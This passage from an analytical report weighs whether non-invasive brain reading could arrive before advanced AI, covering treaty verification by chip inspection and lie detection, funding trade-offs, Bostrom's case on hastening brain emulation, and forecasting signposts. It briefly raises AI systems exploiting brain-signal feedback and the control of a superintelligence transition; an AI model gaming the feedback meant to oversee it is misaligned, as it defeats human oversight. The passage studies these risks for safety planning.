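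For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. So 300 clean checks would make inspectors about 95% confident that less than 1% of the work broke the rules. The calculation doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity, but it assumes that nobody has tampered with the equipment.

Engineers still have to build and test such systems, and auditing the training of a new model is harder than auditing the answers of a finished one. Random checks also miss data centres that inspectors don't know about. Still, these are mostly engineering and intelligence problems, and governments have experience with both from nuclear treaties. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on how well countries can verify it, so progress on verification could make a treaty more likely.

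War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that the evidence a rival needs from an inspection may be inseparable from secrets the inspected country wants to keep. Brain scans would make this problem much worse, because a president in a rival's scanner can't fully control how their brain reacts to an unexpected question, whereas a data centre's operator can control what leaves a sealed room. If the president used a scanner built by their own country instead, the rival would have little reason to believe the result.

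Inspectors would still need to monitor people, because a small team could make progress on better algorithms without a large data centre. *Article IX* of a draft treaty restricting AI research suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations, but it doesn't call for brain scans. The group to watch most closely may be small. The draft's notes cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget to develop a frontier model. If one of 150 researchers were cheating, a 90% accurate lie detector would probably flag that person along with about 15 honest colleagues, and inspectors would then need interviews and records to identify the cheater.

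## Deciding what to develop when the order is uncertain

Funders have to choose projects before anyone knows whether brain reading or advanced AI will arrive first. Some projects make sense whichever comes first, such as cheap tests of whether brain signals add anything to ordinary feedback. Large investments in Level 3, the transcription of silent speech, make sense mainly if advanced AI is likely to take a decade or more.

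### Three cases

The size of the gap matters as well as the order. The table uses the simple formula, with a median wait of 20 years for Level 3 and another five years before it is in use. A near tie means Level 3 comes into use no more than five years before or after the professional milestone.

| AI timeline | Brain reading well before AI | Near tie | AI well before brain reading |
|---|---|---|---|
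| Early | Under 1% | 9% | 91% |
| Middle | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| Late | 49% | 12% | 39% |

These figures ignore any help that advanced AI would give to brain research, which would turn some of the last column into near ties.

If brain reading comes well before advanced AI, developers will have time to record experts as they reason, train models on the recordings and find out whether those models behave better, so new sensors and large data sets are worth developing. Governments would also need rules on who may scan whom, since dictators would have the same time to use the technology.

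If non-invasive brain reading and advanced AI are developed at nearly the same time, delays in deploying brain reading could determine which is in use first. The most useful spending is on steps that take a long time regardless of funding, such as ethical approval, reliability trials and installing scanners where overseers would use them.

If AI comes first, Level 3 would arrive too late to help people oversee the first advanced systems. Overseers would have to rely on ordinary ratings, interpretability and inspections of computer chips. Privacy laws would matter more, because whoever controlled the AI could use it to develop brain reading quickly.

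A few investments are useful in all three cases. One is a trial comparing EEG feedback with cheaper alternatives such as a button press. Researchers could run it now, and a negative result would free money for other work. Others are legal protection for mental privacy and ways to verify AI treaties by inspecting chips.

### The workshop's five responses

*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* lists five responses to the risk that neurotechnology will come too late.

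The first option is to estimate AI's arrival better and speed up the neurotechnologies that could arrive before it. Forecasting is inexpensive, but it is worth funding only if the result could change a decision. If AI is two years away, no plausible estimate for Level 3 would justify a large programme. The organisers also warn that mistaken forecasts could do harm, such as leading funders to abandon a technology that would have been ready in time.

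If AI is close, slowing it down would do more to get Level 3 ready in time than speeding up brain research. But the organisers point out that a slowdown needs many people to cooperate against their financial interests, so neurotechnology funders can't bring it about alone. People who want a delay also disagree about how much is possible. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, its author argues that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could add a lot of time. A critic replies that such broad restrictions are extremely unlikely.

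The third response is to fund each technology in proportion to its expected value. This is a poor rule because a valuable technology may already have all the money it can use. Funders should instead ask how much value another million dollars would add in each case.

The fourth is to use resources more efficiently by avoiding duplicated work and heavy spending on projects that are unlikely to succeed. But participants also wanted to keep investigating all six clusters. The organisers defend this as exploration, which makes sense when people know little about their options. However, exploration is useful only if there is time to act on what it finds. Some duplication is also worthwhile, because without a second look at the MEG word decoder, researchers might still believe that its score came mostly from brain activity.

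For Level 3, spreading effort also looks slightly better than concentrating it. The three-part model gives a 13% chance that researchers solve all three required problems by the end of 2035. Doubling the pace of work on one problem raises this to 20%. Splitting the same extra effort equally, so that work on each problem goes a third faster, raises it to 23%. If one problem turned out to be much harder than the others, concentrating on it would be better.

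The last response is to find more money, for example from investors in healthcare, though most of the available money is for other things. Technopolis News' *Science Corporation valued at $3.5B after $400M round* (2026) describes a large investment in a company whose main product is an implant that restores some vision. Dina's *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M* (2026) describes a closer match, a company called Hemispheric whose AI model reads the brain non-invasively. But the article compares the model's purpose to that of a blood test, which suggests it is meant for medical assessment rather than decoding thoughts. The workshop's organisers had warned that investors' goals might differ from those of safety researchers.

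### Developing the safer technologies first

Differential technology development means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The foreword to Rao's report on a 2024 workshop applies this to whole fields and raises the question of whether faster work on brain interfaces or emulation could make them arrive before unsafe AI. *Cause Area* applies it within neurotechnology, where the aim is to build the most beneficial or risk-reducing tools first.

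The second version depends less on when advanced AI arrives. For example, it is safer to develop devices that only read the brain before ones that also stimulate it, whatever the AI timeline. Funders could also support feedback from willing raters without supporting lie detection. The two share some equipment, but lie detection also needs separate data and tests, which funders can decline to pay for.

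Cvitkovic estimated in 2022 that the world spent about $4 billion a year on non-drug technologies for the brain and spinal cord, almost none of it with this goal. The essay proposes several projects.

| Project | Estimated cost | How it relates to timing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and research on cost-effectiveness | Under $100,000 at first | Can affect decisions within months |
| Patent pool, in which owners license their patents together | Under $100,000 | Works best before one company dominates |
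| Open-source software | $100,000 to a few million dollars | Useful to any team, with any sensor |
| Recruiting volunteers for trials | Up to millions of dollars | Could shorten the deployment lag |
| Temporary organisations that each build one technology | Tens of millions of dollars over about five years | Would finish around the end of 2031 |

Recruiting volunteers seems the best way to address the timing problem. Calibrating decoders for new people is one of the main obstacles to Level 3, and a standing group of healthy volunteers would let researchers test each new decoder quickly.

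The five-year organisations are riskier. The chance that AI will have reached the professional milestone by the end of 2031 is over 80% in the early timeline, 29% in the middle one and 8% in the late one. Other large projects face the same problem. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a brain model that needs five years of data collection, and reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

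### Should anyone hasten brain emulation?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether people worried about AI should try to speed up whole brain emulation. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the argument, gives three possible advantages of emulations over AI designed from scratch: people would understand the emulations' abilities better, the emulations would inherit human values, and they might make the transition to superintelligence slower and easier to control.

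Bostrom doubted all three. Nobody knows how an emulation would behave after someone modified it, and even unmodified people often behave badly. A slower transition might also leave several rival powers in competition, which he considered dangerous.

Another worry was that researchers might learn enough to build neuromorphic AI before they could copy a whole brain. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person's mind or values. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom wrote that emulation efforts "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before producing even a distorted copy of a human mind.

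Even full success with emulation might only postpone the problem, because someone could still build a more capable AI later. The world would then go through two dangerous transitions. Emulations might make the second one safer, since they would be closer to the new AI in speed and ability than ordinary people are. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk was unclear.

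The case for hastening emulation is therefore strongest for someone who doubts that people can control AI by other means, worries little about neuromorphic AI, and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% by default, 15% if emulation comes first and 30% if neuromorphic AI does. Hastening emulation then reduces the risk only if it raises the chance of emulation coming first by more than twice as much as it raises the chance of neuromorphic AI coming first.

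*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be quite bad, because AI companies could use the partial results while the safety benefits would come only at the end. One commenter replied that the harm depends on which part of the brain researchers study. Understanding the cortex's general learning method could help people build powerful AI, but understanding the circuits behind innate drives such as compassion would mainly help them give it good motives.

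The size of the project matters too. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

Bostrom's argument applies only weakly to scanning from outside the head. A half-finished emulation does little for safety, but a device that detects approval can be useful even if nobody reaches Level 3. A scanner isn't a new kind of mind, so it doesn't create a second transition. Its recordings are also too coarse to show how individual neurons learn. *Digital people could make AI safer* similarly suggests that brain interfaces might help with alignment long before emulation is possible, and expresses doubt that neuroscience will lead to more human-like AI.

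The argument applies better to recordings of people reasoning. If Donoso's plan to train models on signs of doubt worked, for instance, the models would get better at solving problems. That could speed up AI as well as help to align it, so researchers should test for both effects before releasing such a data set.

### Could brain data spread powerful AI?

In 2024, Michael Bain and Allan McCay raised a related worry, the "neural democratisation of AI". McCay (2026) summarises the argument that better neurotechnology would produce more brain data, which neuroscientists would use to build better models of the brain. AI researchers could then design systems that need less training data and energy. That would let more companies and countries afford to build leading models, so regulators would have many more developers to watch.

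At least one company is attempting the later steps. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) reports that Flourish raised $500 million to study real neurons and build AI that runs on about as much power as a laptop. If it succeeds, the first result may be another wealthy AI company, since a discovery that costs $500 million doesn't immediately help small companies. But others could copy the method once they knew how it worked.

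Chip inspections would work poorly if a few ordinary computers were enough to train a leading model, because inspectors would have little to count. Governments would then have more reason to monitor people, and neural lie detection would look more attractive even if it were still unreliable.

Scanning from outside the head probably contributes little to this risk. Designing AI that learns as efficiently as the brain would require knowing how neurons change their connections, which EEG and fMRI can't show. But McCay cites an experiment in which EEG patterns improved a transformer, the design behind today's language models, by changing how much attention it paid to each piece of text. McCay also allows that brain-inspired AI might be safer, as Mineault and colleagues have suggested.

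### Different people and different money

*Cause Area* argues that neurotechnology belongs among AI safety projects partly because it mostly doesn't compete with the others for talent. It needs neurobiologists and medical device engineers, who would otherwise be unlikely to work on AI alignment.

That is true of sensors but less true of decoders. Decoding is largely machine learning, and Bashkansky left OpenAI to do it at Conduit. A safety programme that focused on software for Level 3 would compete with interpretability research for some of the same people.

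Money is easier to move between fields than people are. A donor who gives $10 million to brain reading can't also spend it on interpretability, even if the two fields employ different people. The opportunity cost is what that money would have achieved in its best alternative use. If Cvitkovic's estimate of $4 billion in annual neurotechnology spending is right, $10 million would add only 0.25% to a year's total. If the donation replaced money that investors would have provided, its effect would be close to zero.

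The argument from different people and money gives safety researchers a good reason to welcome private investment in neurotechnology, but only a weak reason to fund it themselves. Safety funders can do more by paying for work that investors tend to neglect, such as tests of the language model without brain data, trials comparing brain data with cheaper kinds of feedback, and studies of how AI systems might exploit the brain signal.

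### What a project is worth

Suppose a $50 million project would cut the median wait for Level 3 from 20 years to 18. It is worth funding if

increase in the chance of being in time × value of being in time > cost.

The table shows how valuable it would have to be for Level 3 to be in use before the professional milestone.

| AI timeline | Increase in the chance, in percentage points | Value needed to justify $50 million |
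|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.16 | $31 billion |
| Middle | 2.0 | $2.5 billion |
| Late | 2.2 | $2.3 billion |
| Weighted 40%, 40% and 20% | 1.3 | $3.8 billion |

The project is worth over ten times as much in the middle timeline as in the early one. If AI were a century away, the increase would shrink again, to 1.4 points, because Level 3 would probably come first anyway. Bostrom's condition that the two technologies should arrive close together therefore also applies to scanning.

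Level 3 might also arrive in time but not be useful. If there is only a one in ten chance that it would make AI safer once in use, the benefit if it did would have to be worth $38 billion. That is small compared with the cost of a global catastrophe, but many other safety projects could pass the same test, so a funder still has to compare them.

The value of testing existing EEG feedback depends much less on when advanced AI arrives. Suppose a trial costs $2 million, takes a year, and has a 50% chance of showing that the EEG signal adds no information beyond a button press. For a funder who would otherwise spend $50 million on brain feedback, the expected saving is $25 million.

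*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* does a similar calculation for emulation, which it expects to arrive after AGI. It estimates that spending $100 million beforehand would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months. This would matter only if AI development had been paused and the pause would otherwise have collapsed during those 0.3 months. The memo estimates a 0.3% chance of that timing, and assumes a 1% chance that such a pause happens and emulations are useful. It also assumes that emulations would reduce existential risk by 10 percentage points if they arrived in time. Multiplying these gives a risk reduction of three in a million.

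By the memo's estimate, a $10 million grant would achieve half as much as a $100 million grant, or five times as much per dollar. The inputs are guesses, but smaller grants probably achieve more per dollar in brain reading too, because a small field can't hire and train people quickly enough to use a sudden large increase in funding.

### Signposts

Forecasters can decide in advance which results should change their estimates. The sizes of the changes below are judgement calls, starting from the 20-year wait for Level 3 and the 40%, 40% and 20% weights on the three AI timelines. Moving ten percentage points from the late timeline to the early one would lower Level 3's combined chance of being in use first by about five percentage points.

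The signposts on moral judgements and consumer devices adapt forecasting questions from *Cause Area*.

| Check at the end of | Signpost and threshold | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | METR reports an AI time horizon of at least 170 hours | Move 10 points of weight from the late AI timeline to the early one | If the horizon is still under 60 hours, move 10 points from early to middle |
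| 2027 | Conduit or Sabi shows at most 50% word errors on silent speech in new people, at least 20 points better than the language model alone | Cut the Level 3 wait to 10 years | Give company dates less weight |
| 2028 | AI invents a training method as good as a recent human one it hasn't seen | Move 10 points from late to early | If it achieves under half the human gain, move 10 points from early to middle |
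| 2028 | With 400 hours of typing data, an MEG decoder gets at most 13% of characters wrong before a language model corrects them | Expect more data to keep helping | Above 18%, assume a high error floor and lengthen the Level 3 wait to 25 years |
| 2028 | An MEG or EEG decoder identifies imagined words 40% of the time from a list of five (chance 20%), with controls for muscle signals | Cut the Level 3 wait to 15 years | If it is still at chance after 100 hours from one person, lengthen the wait to 30 years |
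| 2028 | The leading AI countries agree to a verified slowdown | Add the expected delay to the wait for AI | No change |
| 2029 | A wearable EEG device meets the Level 1 criterion in at least 20 people | Start counting the two-year lag to use | Double the Level 1 wait from three years to six |
| 2030 | A scanner predicts yes-or-no moral judgements with over 90% accuracy, at least 10 points better than software that sees only the question | Cut the Level 4 wait from 30 years to 20 | No change |
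| 2030 | A non-invasive device that decodes words or reactions has a million users | Cut the Level 3 lag from five years to three | No change |
| 2035 | A lie detector meets the Level 5 criterion on people who have practised beating it | Start counting the lag to use, and bring in legal limits immediately | Keep the 40-year wait |
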